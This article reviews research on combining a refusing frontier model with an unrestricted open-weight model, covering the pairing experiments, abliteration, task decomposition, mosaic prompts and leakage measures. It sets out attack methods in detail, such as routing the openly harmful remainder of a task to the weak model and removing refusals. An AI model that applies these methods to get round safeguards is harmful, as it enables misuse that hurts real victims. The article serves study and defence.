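# Combining safeguarded frontier models with weaker unrestricted open models

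## How a refusing model and an unrestricted model can be combined

A user can combine a safeguarded AI model with an unrestricted one to complete a harmful task that neither model completes alone. Developers train safeguarded models to refuse harmful requests, and often filter their inputs and outputs. These are usually frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. An unrestricted model complies with harmful requests, either because its refusal training was weak or because someone has removed it, and it is usually less capable. The user gives the capable model the parts of the task that are hard but look harmless, and gives the weaker model the part that is easy but openly harmful. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, formalized the idea and found that pairs of models succeeded far more often than either model by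 itself on several kinds of harmful task. This is awkward for developers because the safeguarded model behaves exactly as intended throughout, without being tricked or giving any harmful answers.

### Refusals, open weights and the removal of refusals

Refusal training teaches a model which requests to decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes the traditional form, in which the model either complies fully or refuses outright, depending on the request's apparent intent. This approach is brittle because the model can respond differently to requests for the same information. When Yuan and colleagues gave two such requests for technical information to o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, it fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the more suspicious-sounding one.

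For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a training method that scores the answer rather than the request. Each answer gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product $h \cdot s$, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is. In controlled experiments, this made answers safer on requests that have both legitimate and harmful uses. But both scores depend on a single prompt and final answer, so an answer that is harmless in itself gets a full safety score whatever the user does with it next.

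A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and an open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run privately and modify. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer loses control over a model by releasing it this way. Users can trivially switch off any filter that sits outside the model, and further training can undo the refusals inside it. The developer can't monitor how people use the model or recall the copies if it turns out to be dangerous.

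Removing a model's refusals costs little compared with building a model. It can be done through further training that rewards compliance, or by editing the weights directly, which is known as abliteration. Newer models don't reliably resist abliteration. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared an older and a newer release in five pairs of open-weight models and found that the newer one sometimes kept many more of its refusals after the edit and sometimes kept fewer. Most users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove refusals themselves, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, but they can use the modified models that others publish. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their refusals removed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and other users had repackaged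 each of them 2.4 times on average.

Removing a model's refusals makes it more willing to comply but hardly more capable. Young cites one measurement in which such an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. A small model is therefore still limited by its size after the edit, and many of the available models are small. Of the entries that 10a Labs found, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop or a consumer graphics card.

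### The assumption under test

According to Jones and colleagues, the way developers release models rests, at least in principle, on an argument that every release is safe. In this argument, only frontier models are capable of complex harmful tasks, and they refuse them. Weaker models may comply, but they aren't capable enough for their compliance to matter.

This can go wrong in two ways. One is that a premise stops being true, for instance because the compliant models are no longer weak. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap in index points was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag at 6 to 7 months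 as of October 2026. "Weak" therefore has to mean weaker than the current frontier, because a good open-weight model today is about as capable as a strong model from the recent past.

The argument can also fail when both premises are true. Jones and colleagues study this case, in which the frontier model refuses every harmful request and the compliant model is too weak to produce the harmful output alone, but a user with access to both still gets it.

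OpenAI applied the assumption with some care when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) asks whether a hostile user could train the model up to the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cyber, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. To answer these questions, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as the hostile user in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assuming technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model until it refused nearly 0% of unsafe prompts, without losing general capability, and then trained it for skill in biology and in cyber. The resulting models were less capable overall than o3, which was itself below "High", and were at most marginally better than existing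 open models at biology.

This is a much more serious test than asking the released model harmful questions and counting refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must test it after malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues also considered combined use when they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as a rough upper bound on what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting up harmful questions. But that bound doesn't measure how often one person would succeed by using an o3 that still refuses together with a gpt-oss that no longer does.

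### The threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants and what the attacker can do. In the one that Jones and colleagues use, the adversary has a set of models $\mathcal{M}$. Each model $m$ turns a prompt $x$ into an output $o = m(x)$. A yes/no test $r$ gives $r(o) = 1$ if the output is what the adversary was after, and 0 otherwise. At turn $n$ the adversary sees the transcript so far,

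$$\tau = \{(m_1, x_1, o_1), \dots, (m_{n-1}, x_{n-1}, o_{n-1})\},$$

and chooses the next model and the next prompt, so the adversary is a function $a(\mathcal{M}, \tau, r) = (x_n, m_n)$. It wins as soon as $r(o_n) = 1$, and it loses after $N$ turns without success.

As a harmless example, suppose the forbidden output is a sonnet in correct metre that insults the mayor. The safeguarded model writes excellent sonnets but refuses to insult anyone, while the unrestricted model will write the insults but can't keep a metre. At turn 1, the adversary asks the safeguarded model for a sonnet about the mayor and gets a polite one. At turn 2, it gives that sonnet to the unrestricted model and asks it to replace a few adjectives with rude ones that fit the metre. The resulting sonnet meets both requirements after two turns.

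$r$ depends only on the finished product, so the safeguarded model need not have produced anything objectionable along the way. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains just one model, the setup reduces to ordinary misuse of a single model, which developers traditionally test for. In the 2025 conference version, Jones and colleagues give the matching definition of safety, under which a model is safe with respect to a harmful task if it fails to accomplish that task itself. Both sonnet writers are safe in this sense, one because it refuses and the other because it is incompetent. The definition doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and the adversary exploits the difference between them.

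The test in this threat model covers only whether an output, such as a text or an image, is harmful, not whether it leads to harm in the world. Nobody monitors the adversary, and a query has no penalty beyond using up a turn. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar attacker, who has one model of each kind, and adds a defender who can see the stream of queries sent to the safeguarded model.

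The adversary must also be limited in ability. Someone who can write the insulting sonnet unaided can paste it into any model and ask for a copy. The copy passes the test, so this person "misuses" one model as successfully as two, and comparing one model with two is uninformative. Jones and colleagues argue that the limit is realistic in two settings. In the first, a person wants to automate the misuse and must fix a single strategy in advance. In the second, the models are better than any human at the task, so no human could supply the answer. Their experiments are mostly about automation.

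Any measured gain is therefore specific to adversaries of a particular skill level. An expert who could do most of the work alone would presumably gain less from combining the models. A complete novice might not know how to split the task, unless a model does that too.

### Jailbreaking, splitting and pairing

Discussions of misuse often run together three techniques that work differently and call for different defences.

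Jailbreaking means finding an input that makes a safeguarded model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In the sonnet case, the adversary gets the model that writes good poetry to write the insults. The harmful output comes from the safeguarded model, and the safeguard has failed. This is also true when the attacker develops the input on an open-weight model and then uses it on the closed one, because the open-weight model serves only to find the input.

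In task decomposition with one model, the adversary asks the model for pieces of a task separately and then combines them. The adversary might ask the good poet for a list of rhymes, then for a lesson in metre, then for a summary of the mayor's record, and write the poem from these. No safeguard has failed in the usual sense, because each answer was fine on its own. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2025) argues on similar grounds that resistance to adversarial prompts is not enough for safety. However, every piece has to look harmless to the one model available. If a piece stays openly harmful however the adversary splits the task, the model refuses it, and the attempt stalls unless someone else can do that piece.

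Pairing two models removes this limit by sending the piece that the safeguarded model would refuse to a model that won't refuse it. Of the three techniques, only this one needs a second model that will comply. It also makes tasks with a harmful remainder feasible, provided that the remainder is easy enough for the weaker model.

Jones and colleagues used two baselines to separate the effect of splitting a task from the effect of pairing two models. In the "single-shot" baseline, one model gets the whole task in one prompt. In the "single-model decomposition" baseline, the adversary splits the task the same way but sends every piece to the same model. The pair has to beat both baselines to show that the second model helps, because a gain over the single-shot baseline alone may come mostly from splitting the task.

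The risk from combining models persists, as Jones and colleagues put it, "even for systems that cannot be jailbroken", so preventing jailbreaks is not a sufficient defence. The attacker also doesn't need to use both models at the same time. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes a variant in which the attacker trains the open model on the safeguarded model's answers and afterwards needs only the open one.

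### Uplift of the pair

Uplift, in work on misuse, normally means the increase in success at a harmful task that a model gives over what the user could do without it. For combinations the useful quantity holds the user fixed and compares models with models. The uplift of the pair is the success rate of the two models together minus that of the better one alone:

$$U = p_{\text{pair}} - \max(p_{\text{unrestricted}},\; p_{\text{safeguarded}}).$$

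Suppose that, out of 100 harmful tasks, the unrestricted model alone completes 5, the safeguarded model alone completes none because it refuses, and the pair completes 30. The pair's uplift over the better single model is then 25 percentage points.

Brown and colleagues use a similar measure called misuse uplift, which is the success rate of an attack minus that of the weak model alone. With the numbers above, it is also 25 points. If the safeguarded model refused less consistently and completed 20 of the 100 tasks when asked directly, misuse uplift would still be 25 points, but the uplift of the pair would fall to 10, because the safeguarded model alone could do most of what the pair achieved. Misuse uplift can also be positive without any pairing, since the attack may be a plain jailbreak.

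The size of $U$ depends heavily on how hard the tester tried with each model alone. If the unrestricted model in the original example reaches 12% once the tester splits the tasks for it, the uplift of the pair is 18 points, not 25. If a good jailbreak gets the safeguarded model to 40%, the uplift is minus 10, and an attacker would do better using that model alone. Jones and colleagues, whose claim is about an adversary of fixed strength, concede that they didn't exhaustively try to jailbreak their frontier models and that better jailbreaks might beat the combination on some of their tasks.

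The measured uplift also depends on the choice of tasks. If the unrestricted model alone completes 90% of them, the pair can add at most 10 percentage points. If the frontier model couldn't complete the tasks even without refusals, the pair can gain little. There is much room for uplift only on tasks that the weak model fails and the frontier model could complete but refuses, and many test sets don't include tasks that hard. Brown and colleagues found that web searches and open models without refusals were enough to solve most existing safety test tasks, so a tester who used those tasks would see almost no uplift from pairing, however large it is on harder ones.

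## The first experiments with code, images, scripts and simulated persuasion

Jones and colleagues tested four kinds of harmful task in April and May 2024 and presented the results at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025. Their frontier models were three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from least to most capable) and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. The weak models, all open, were Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and larger Mixtral 8x7B, and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5. These models are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence of how pairing works than of how much harm a pair could do today.

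A human decided in advance how to split the work between the models for code with deliberate security flaws and for explicit images, while the weak model decided for hacking scripts and manipulative messages. Jones and colleagues used the weak language models as released, with any refusal training intact, and this affected some of the results.

### Flawed code

An attacker might want to slip code with a hidden security flaw into an open-source project and exploit the flaw once people use the code. To imitate this, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write 100 programming questions, at the level of an advanced programming class, and three possible security flaws for each. In each of the 300 examples, the goal was a program that worked and contained the given flaw.

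The frontier model wrote an ordinary program from a request that didn't mention the flaw, and the weak model then added the flaw. GPT-4, which wasn't being tested, judged whether the program would work without further changes and whether it contained the flaw. An output counted as a success only if GPT-4 answered yes to both.

The table gives success rates in percent, with errors of one standard deviation. The uplift with Opus is the combined result minus the weak model's better result, because Opus alone scored zero on both whole and split tasks.

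| Weak model | Alone, whole task | Alone, split task | With Opus | Uplift of the pair with Opus | With Sonnet | With Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 ± 1.7 | 10.0 | 8.0 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 ± 1.1 | 4.0 | 1.3 ± 0.7 | 2.3 ± 0.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 ± 0.8 | 3.3 ± 1.0 | 42.7 ± 2.9 | 39.4 | 39.3 ± 2.8 | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 ± 2.5 | 17.0 ± 2.2 | 49.7 ± 2.9 | 25.4 | 40.0 ± 2.8 | 42.0 ± 2.8 |
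| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 ± 2.5 | 16.3 ± 2.1 | 31.3 ± 2.7 | 6.0 | 29.7 ± 2.6 | 24.3 ± 2.5 |

The clearest case is Llama 2 70B with Opus, which succeeded 42.7% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% for Llama alone. It also shows why the single-model decomposition baseline matters. When Llama worked alone, splitting the task from one prompt into two steps cut its refusal rate from 46.3% to 3.0%, but raised its success rate only from 2.0% to 3.3%. This mostly solved the refusals, but Llama still failed because it couldn't write the program, and the success rate jumped only when Opus wrote it instead.

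Jones and colleagues also tried the Claude models as editors. Sonnet and Opus refused every time and scored zero no matter which model had written the original program, and Haiku never scored above 4.0%. These results confirmed that combining two capable models achieves almost nothing if neither will do the harmful part.

Splitting the task lowered the scores of both Mistral models, from 24.3% to 17.0% for Mistral 7B and from 25.3% to 16.3% for Mixtral. Compared only with the split-task baseline, Opus would appear to provide 33 points of uplift for Mistral 7B and 15 for Mixtral, but an attacker without Opus would do better to give the weak model the whole task. The pair's uplift is therefore calculated by subtracting the better single-model result from the pair's result.

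By the paper's definition, Mistral 7B wasn't a safe model for these tasks, since it accomplished almost a quarter of them itself, and neither was Mixtral. Llama 2 70B with Opus is much closer to a combination of safe models. In the conference version, Jones and colleagues consider defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce harmful output. They reject this definition because it would make a spell-checker unsafe for passing harmful text through. It would also count a new frontier model that always refused as safe, even if the model gave existing open models dangerous new abilities.

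### Explicit images

The image experiment used three sets of 100 scene descriptions, all of adults: everyday activities, activities in unrealistic settings, and yoga on a beach. Jones and colleagues chose the unrealistic settings because such images are hard to make without AI, and yoga because it involves unusual poses. DALL-E 3 produced an ordinary picture of each scene, and a version of Stable Diffusion trained for editing made it explicit. In the split-task baseline, Stable Diffusion did both steps.

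| Set of scenes | Stable Diffusion alone, whole task | Stable Diffusion alone, split task | DALL-E 3 alone | Pair | Uplift of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday activities | 1.0 ± 1.0 | 4.0 ± 2.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 ± 3.5 | 10 |
| Unrealistic settings | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 0.0 | 30.0 ± 4.6 | 28 |
| Yoga on a beach | 0.0 | 12.0 ± 3.2 | 1.0 ± 1.0 | 54.0 ± 5.0 | 42 |

The image experiment is the only one of the four with human graders. Because the images were sensitive, Jones and colleagues labelled them themselves, and counted an image as a success if it was explicit, of high quality and true to the description. They shuffled the images from all conditions and labelled them with the source models hidden. This blinding was probably imperfect. They describe Stable Diffusion's own pictures as unrealistic and DALL-E 3's as high-quality, so a grader could often have guessed the source.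 But the gaps for the unrealistic and yoga scenes are too large for a modest bias to explain.

Pairing gave the smallest uplift on everyday activities. The larger gains on the other two sets may come as much from the wording of the prompts as from the greater difficulty of the scenes, because for those sets Jones and colleagues worded the harmless request to DALL-E 3 to make the later edit easier.

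Jones and colleagues wrote in a plain-language summary for the conference that combinations sometimes outperform individual models by a factor of ten. This is true of the unrealistic scenes (30% against 2%) and of Llama 2 70B with Opus (42.7% against 3.3%). These ratios depend heavily on how close the weak model's score is to zero. In the two experiments where the weak model chose how to split the task, the pair never did much more than double the best single result.

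### Hacking scripts

Some harmful tasks have no obvious harmless part that a person could separate out. For these, Jones and colleagues had the weak model propose three harmless tasks related to the harmful one. The frontier model solved them, and the weak model then attempted the original task with the three solutions in its prompt as worked examples, so no part of the final product had to come from the frontier model. In the sonnet case, the weak poet would ask the good one for polite sonnets about three other officials and use them as patterns for a rude one.

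Claude 3 Opus wrote 130 hacking tasks for this experiment, each difficult but solvable with one script. GPT-4 again did the grading. The weak models were Mistral 7B and Mixtral, because the Llama 2 models couldn't accept prompts long enough to include the worked examples.

Mixtral alone succeeded on 10.8 ± 2.7% of the tasks when it was given each one whole, and on 8.5 ± 2.4% when it also wrote its own worked examples. With examples from Opus, it succeeded on 21.5 ± 3.6%. Pairing the models thus doubled the number of successful scripts from 14 to 28, an uplift of about 11 percentage points. Mistral 7B went from 2.3 ± 1.3% to 5.4 ± 2.0% with Opus, or from 3 scripts to 7, which is too few to conclude much from.

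The single-model baseline again helps separate these effects, this time for Haiku. Haiku alone refused 85.4% of the whole tasks and succeeded on 3.8 ± 1.7%. When it first solved three related harmless tasks and then saw its own solutions, it refused only 55.4% and succeeded on 10.8 ± 2.7%, as often as Mixtral alone. This partly safeguarded model thus became almost three times as successful without a partner, largely because it refused less. When Mixtral used Haiku's examples instead, the success rate was 17.7 ± 3.3%. That is 14 points above Haiku's rate on whole tasks, but only 7 points above the best single-model result.

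Jones and colleagues also point out that a model can gain from a partner that is either more or less capable than itself. Haiku did slightly better with examples from Opus (13.1 ± 3.0%) than with its own, though the gain of about 2 points is well within the error. Combining Haiku with Mixtral worked better still, and this result fits the basic idea better because Mixtral complies with requests that Haiku refuses.

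### Messages to simulated users

In the last experiment, the goal was to write three short posts that would make a particular user think worse of a particular politician. Jones and colleagues didn't want to manipulate real people, so they had GPT-4 simulate each user by reading the user's past tweets and predicting whether the user would engage with each post and feel worse about the politician afterwards. The tweets came from 100 accounts that belonged to a Russian disinformation operation. Jones and colleagues could get these tweets without paying for access to the platform's data, and using them raised fewer privacy concerns.

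The experiment used only one pair of models, Mistral 7B as the weak model and Claude 3 Opus as the frontier model, because the tweet histories made the prompts so long that they quickly hit the provider's usage limits, and testing one frontier model took days. The pair followed the same procedure as for the scripts. Mistral proposed harmless tasks that required similar inferences from the tweets, Opus solved them, and Mistral wrote the posts. The tests covered 100 combinations of a politician with one user, and 100 of a politician with two users, where the same post had to work on both users.

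| Target | Mistral 7B alone, whole task | Mistral 7B alone, split task | Pair | Uplift of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulated user | 47.3 ± 2.9 | 68.0 ± 2.7 | 71.7 ± 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Two simulated users | 17.7 ± 2.2 | 25.3 ± 2.5 | 33.7 ± 2.7 | 8.4 |

Opus alone scored zero throughout. In the paper's text, the improvement from pairing is 5% for one user and 33% for two. These are relative increases over the split-task baseline, equal to only about 4 and 8 percentage points.

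The split-task baseline changes the conclusion here. For one user, the pair scored 24 points higher than Mistral attempting the whole task, but Mistral alone scored 21 points higher when it split the task and did every step itself. Opus added 4 points, which is about the size of the error on that difference. For two users, Opus added roughly half of the 16-point gain, which is more likely to be a real effect.

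Jones and colleagues conclude from the comparison that combining models is especially important for harder tasks. This would make sense if reconciling two people's preferences takes more capability than Mistral has. But the two uplifts differ by only about 5 points, with an error of about 5 points on that difference, so this experiment is weak evidence for their conclusion.

### Whether the danger grows as both models improve

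Jones and colleagues argue that the risk from combining models will keep growing as both frontier and weak models improve. They base this on the code and script experiments. In the code experiment, for example, four of the five weak models did best with Opus, the most capable frontier model.

The evidence that a more capable frontier model helps the pair is thin. Averaged over the five weak models, the pair's success rate on the code tasks was 23.7% with Haiku, 23.7% with Sonnet and 27.5% with Opus. Sonnet did no better than Haiku, although Anthropic ranks it higher. For hacking scripts, Mixtral did slightly worse with Sonnet than with Haiku, and its gain with Opus was about as large as the error. A plausible explanation is that even Haiku could write most of the harmless programs, so a more capable frontier model added little. Harder tasks might show a larger benefit, but none of the tasks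 in these experiments clearly separated the Claude models.

The reported errors probably also understate the uncertainty in the code experiment. They are the size you would expect from 300 independent examples, but each programming question appears three times with different flaws. If the frontier model's program for a question doesn't work, all three examples are likely to fail.

The differences between the weak models are much larger but don't always go in the predicted direction. Llama 2 7B did better than the larger Llama 2 13B with every version of Claude. Jones and colleagues attribute this to refusals. When paired with Opus, the 13B model refused to edit in the flaw 83.7% of the time, and the 7B model 45.0%. Among the examples where the weak model produced a script, the success rates with Opus are about 18% for the 7B model, 25% for the 13B model and 43% for the 70B model. This order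 matches their capabilities, as expected, although the 13B figure is based on only about 50 scripts.

This supports the explanation but weakens the original claim, because the weak models that Jones and colleagues class as more capable are also the ones that rarely refused. Much of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from refusals rather than capability. An attacker could remove the refusals, so the smaller Llama models' low scores are a poor guide to what a determined person would get from them.

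Mixtral is a more serious exception. With Opus it succeeded on 31.3% of the code examples, against 49.7% for the smaller Mistral 7B, and neither model refused. With Haiku, Mixtral scored 24.3%, slightly below the 25.3% it reached alone, so adding Haiku gave no measurable improvement. On hacking scripts, however, Mixtral with Opus was four times as successful as Mistral 7B with Opus. One possible reason is that the weak model only had to make an edit in the code experiment, but in the script experiment it had to think of useful related tasks and then write the harmful script itself. The size or general ability of the weak models didn't reliably predict which one would be most dangerous when combined with a frontier model.

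The claim is also about the pair's success rate, and uplift can follow a different pattern. With Opus, the uplift on flawed code was 39 points for Llama 2 70B, which could do almost none of the tasks alone. It was 25 points for Mistral 7B and 6 for Mixtral, which could each do about a quarter of the tasks alone. As a weak model gets better at the harmful task, it depends less on the frontier model. Brown and colleagues later found a similar pattern on biology questions, with generally smaller uplift for stronger open models.

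But a model can also be too weak to use the help. On flawed code, Llama 2 7B never succeeded alone and Llama 2 70B succeeded in only a few cases, yet 7B gained only 10 points from the same programs by Opus. Refusals explain part of this small gain, but 7B also did worse than 70B on the examples it answered. The uplift was therefore largest for a model that could use Opus's work but could not do the task well without it.

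The pair's success rate matters to a potential victim, and it seems likely to rise as models improve. For a developer who wants to know how much its frontier model contributes, the uplift is more relevant, and the experiments don't show that it rises steadily.

### Weaknesses of the tasks and graders

Language models wrote almost everything in these experiments, including the questions. Jones and colleagues say they couldn't find existing datasets for the specific kinds of misuse that worried them, and that generating tasks was cheap and let them control the difficulty. They concede that the questions vary slightly less than questions written by people would, but argue that very similar questions would have pushed success rates towards 0% or 100%, whereas many of the rates fall well in between.

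This reasonably answers the worry about variety, but it doesn't show that the tasks resemble what attackers want to do. A program that answers an exam-style question is very different from a change that the maintainers of a real project would accept. Claude 3 Opus wrote the code and script tasks and then served as the strongest frontier model, which could have favoured it over Haiku and Sonnet. Any such advantage would mainly affect the scaling claim, since all three Claude models produced large gains for Llama 2 70B.

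GPT-4's role as grader is the bigger problem. Jones and colleagues chose it because experts would have been too expensive for the code experiment's 12,000 outputs, and they report that even some experts struggled to judge correctness without help from a language model. They argue that an inaccurate grader would affect single models and pairs about equally. In the script and message experiments, the same weak model also wrote the final output in both conditions. They never tuned their method to raise GPT-4's scores, and the images, which people graded, showed the same general pattern.

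*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) gives independent reason to doubt GPT-4's judgement of security flaws. It reports a test on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other with the vulnerability repaired. GPT-4 classified both correctly in only 12.9% of pairs, compared with 22.7% expected from random guessing, and called both vulnerable in 54.3%. The comparison with Jones and colleagues' experiment isn't exact, because they told GPT-4 which flaw to look for, which may be easier.

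If GPT-4 did report flaws too readily, it would add the most false successes to whichever system wrote the most working programs without the flaw. A success required both a working program and a flaw, so a false report of a flaw could create a false success only if the program worked. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly reports the flaw in one out of five programs that lack it. If, in 100 attempts, the weak model alone writes 5 working programs without the flaw and the pair writes 40, GPT-4 would add 1 false success to the weak model's score and 8 to the pair's. One could measure this error by having GPT-4 grade the frontier model's programs before the weak model edits them.

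An error of that size wouldn't remove the 39-point uplift for Llama 2 70B, and Jones and colleagues also say that the size of the jump makes the qualitative result more robust. The same error could easily account for the 6-point uplift for Mixtral. It would be best to run the scripts in a test environment before relying on their 11-point uplift.

The message experiment depends on GPT-4 even more, since GPT-4 both simulated the people and did the grading. Jones and colleagues call the experiment "entirely synthetic", but they argue that, apart from the choice of tweets, it matches what a real adversary might do, because the adversary would use the same strategy on real users. It is therefore a fair test of the attacker's procedure, but the outcome is only GPT-4's prediction of how someone would react. For that reason, and because the uplifts were small, it is the weakest of the four experiments.

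Brown and colleagues criticise earlier tests of task splitting, including this one, for using tasks that frontier models answer without refusing or that need manual checking. The criticism about refusals hardly applies to the code experiment, where Sonnet and Opus refused every task, although Haiku answered some of the hacking tasks. The criticism about manual checking is fairer, since that is why GPT-4 was used as the grader.

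### Little effort at jailbreaking

Jones and colleagues tried only simple variants of two known jailbreaking techniques on the frontier models. The zeros for Claude in the tables may therefore reflect weak jailbreak attempts, and the uplifts calculated here would be smaller if the baseline were a good jailbreak.

In the 2025 version, Jones and colleagues call this concern "largely irrelevant". Their experiments hold the adversary's strength fixed, and that adversary gained from combining models. Human attackers also have limited strength, so they might still succeed by combining models when jailbreaking has become impossible or beyond their resources.

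This is a good answer if the claim is that combinations can succeed where a given attacker's other methods fail, because one clear example establishes that. It doesn't establish the size of the effect. Testing whether an attacker in 2024 would have done better by pairing Claude with Llama or by jailbreaking Claude would require giving both methods the same budget. Brown and colleagues later made that comparison on other tasks, and the better method depended on the frontier model.

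The adversary also used the pair in a simple way, following a fixed script without adjusting its requests after seeing an answer. Jones and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what combinations can do. They suggest that a weak model could act as an agent that calls the frontier model repeatedly, or be trained to exploit a particular frontier model. Their reasoning holds for the pair's success rates but not for the uplift, because a better attacker might also get more out of each model alone.

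### The case for publishing

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they were releasing a new way to misuse models. They told frontier developers about their findings and say they included only comparatively weak methods of combining models. However, they made their code and data public.

They give two main reasons for publishing. They expect that secrecy would have failed, since computer security research has repeatedly found that hiding a weakness doesn't stop attackers from discovering it. They also thought it better to warn developers early, while frontier models were less capable and misuse did less damage, in the hope of preventing riskier releases later.

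The argument about secrecy is plausible here because the basic idea is so simple that anyone who has had a request refused and has a second model at hand might think of trying it. But the usual case for disclosing a security weakness also relies on someone being able to fix it, and Jones and colleagues say themselves that the risk needs new types of defence. In the meantime, developers could use the warning mainly to test for combined use. Brown and colleagues were more cautious with their own test questions and made researchers apply for access.

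## Why safe answers can add up to harmful knowledge

Jones and colleagues showed that pairing works with particular models on particular tasks. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had already argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that better filters wouldn't be enough to prevent it, because a user can assemble permitted answers into a forbidden text even if the filter judges every answer correctly. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, most of the same researchers measured what such a user learns and examined what a provider would have to give up to prevent this.

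### Permitted pieces of a forbidden text

The 2023 paper uses "censorship" for any method by which a provider restricts the texts that go into a model or come out of it. The provider has a set $P$ of permissible texts. The filter $f$ lets a text $x$ through if it belongs to $P$, and otherwise replaces it with a permissible text $x'$, such as a refusal:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \in P \\ x' & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

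A complex text $w$ consists of parts $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and a structure $S$ that fits them together, so $w = S(e_1, \dots, e_n)$. A user can ask for each part in a separate conversation, so that the filter checks it without access to the other parts or the structure. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. They credit Isaac Asimov with a very similar loophole in his Three Laws of Robotics, which lets several robots together poison a person through actions that each seem innocent.

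This proves less than it might seem to. A model that is allowed to output letters can supply the parts of any forbidden text, but only someone who already knows the text could put them in order. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the attack works only if the user knows the structure and what to ask for, and they say the practical risk has to be assessed case by case. A second model matters because it might supply the structure when the user can't.

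The paper also argues that filters can't reliably judge texts by their meaning. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is permissible. The paper concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. It also proves that a filter that sees only a model's output can't be reliable if it doesn't know how the user will interpret that output.

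A provider could avoid these problems by allowing only pre-approved templates and checking every combination of them in advance. The model would then be little more than a large lookup table, and the checking could require unreasonable resources. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Position*, the conference version of their paper, that censorship can't guarantee safety "without severe restrictions on model usefulness". They needed a way to measure leaked information to determine how severe those restrictions would be.

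### A measure of what leaks out

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A "security adversary", such as a jailbreaker, wants the model to produce a forbidden output and either succeeds or fails. An "inferential adversary" wants the answer to a forbidden question and doesn't care whether any single output is forbidden. This adversary can partly succeed, so Glukhov and colleagues measure success by how far the adversary's belief moves towards the right answer.

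Let $q$ be the forbidden question and $a^*$ its correct answer. Before the exchange, the adversary gives $a^*$ the probability $p(a^* \mid q)$. After collecting a set of questions and replies $h$, the probability is $p(a^* \mid h, q)$. The impermissible information leakage is

$$\text{IIL} = p(a^* \mid h, q)\,\log \frac{p(a^* \mid h, q)}{p(a^* \mid q)}.$$

In words, it is the final belief in the correct answer times the logarithm of the factor by which that belief grew.

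As a harmless example, suppose that an AI assistant has booked Anna a surprise trip to Lisbon and mustn't tell her where she is going. Anna knows that it is one of four cities and gives each a probability of 25%. She asks three ordinary questions about packing. Each reply is three times as likely if the destination is Lisbon as if it is any of the other cities, so each one triples the odds of Lisbon, from 1:3 to 3:3, 9:3 and finally 27:3. With natural logarithms, the leakage is:

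| Replies so far | Anna's belief in Lisbon | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 90% | 1.15 |

No reply mentions Lisbon, so a filter that looks for the name of the destination would let all three through.

The formula multiplies by the final belief because the growth factor alone can be misleading. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but only the first leaves the adversary with a usable answer. With the weighting, the leakages are about 1.98 and 0.02. The measure also doesn't count false conclusions, so if the replies had convinced Anna that she was going to Rome, the provider would have leaked nothing.

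### The guarantee and its price

A provider can't know in advance which replies an adversary will get, so the guarantee limits the average leakage over the possible replies. Write $I(p; q_1, \dots, q_k)$ for the expected leakage to an adversary with starting belief $p$ who asks $k$ questions. A safe mechanism must keep it below a limit $\epsilon$ for every starting belief in a set $\Phi$ and for every choice of questions:

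$$\sup_{p \in \Phi;\; q_1, \dots, q_k} I(p; q_1, \dots, q_k) \le \epsilon.$$

Checking every combination of $k$ questions is impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues limit the leakage from each reply to $\epsilon$. They prove that the total leakage is at most $k\epsilon$ plus a term for how much the replies depend on each other. If the replies are independent once the true answer is fixed, this term is zero and the bound is $k\epsilon$.

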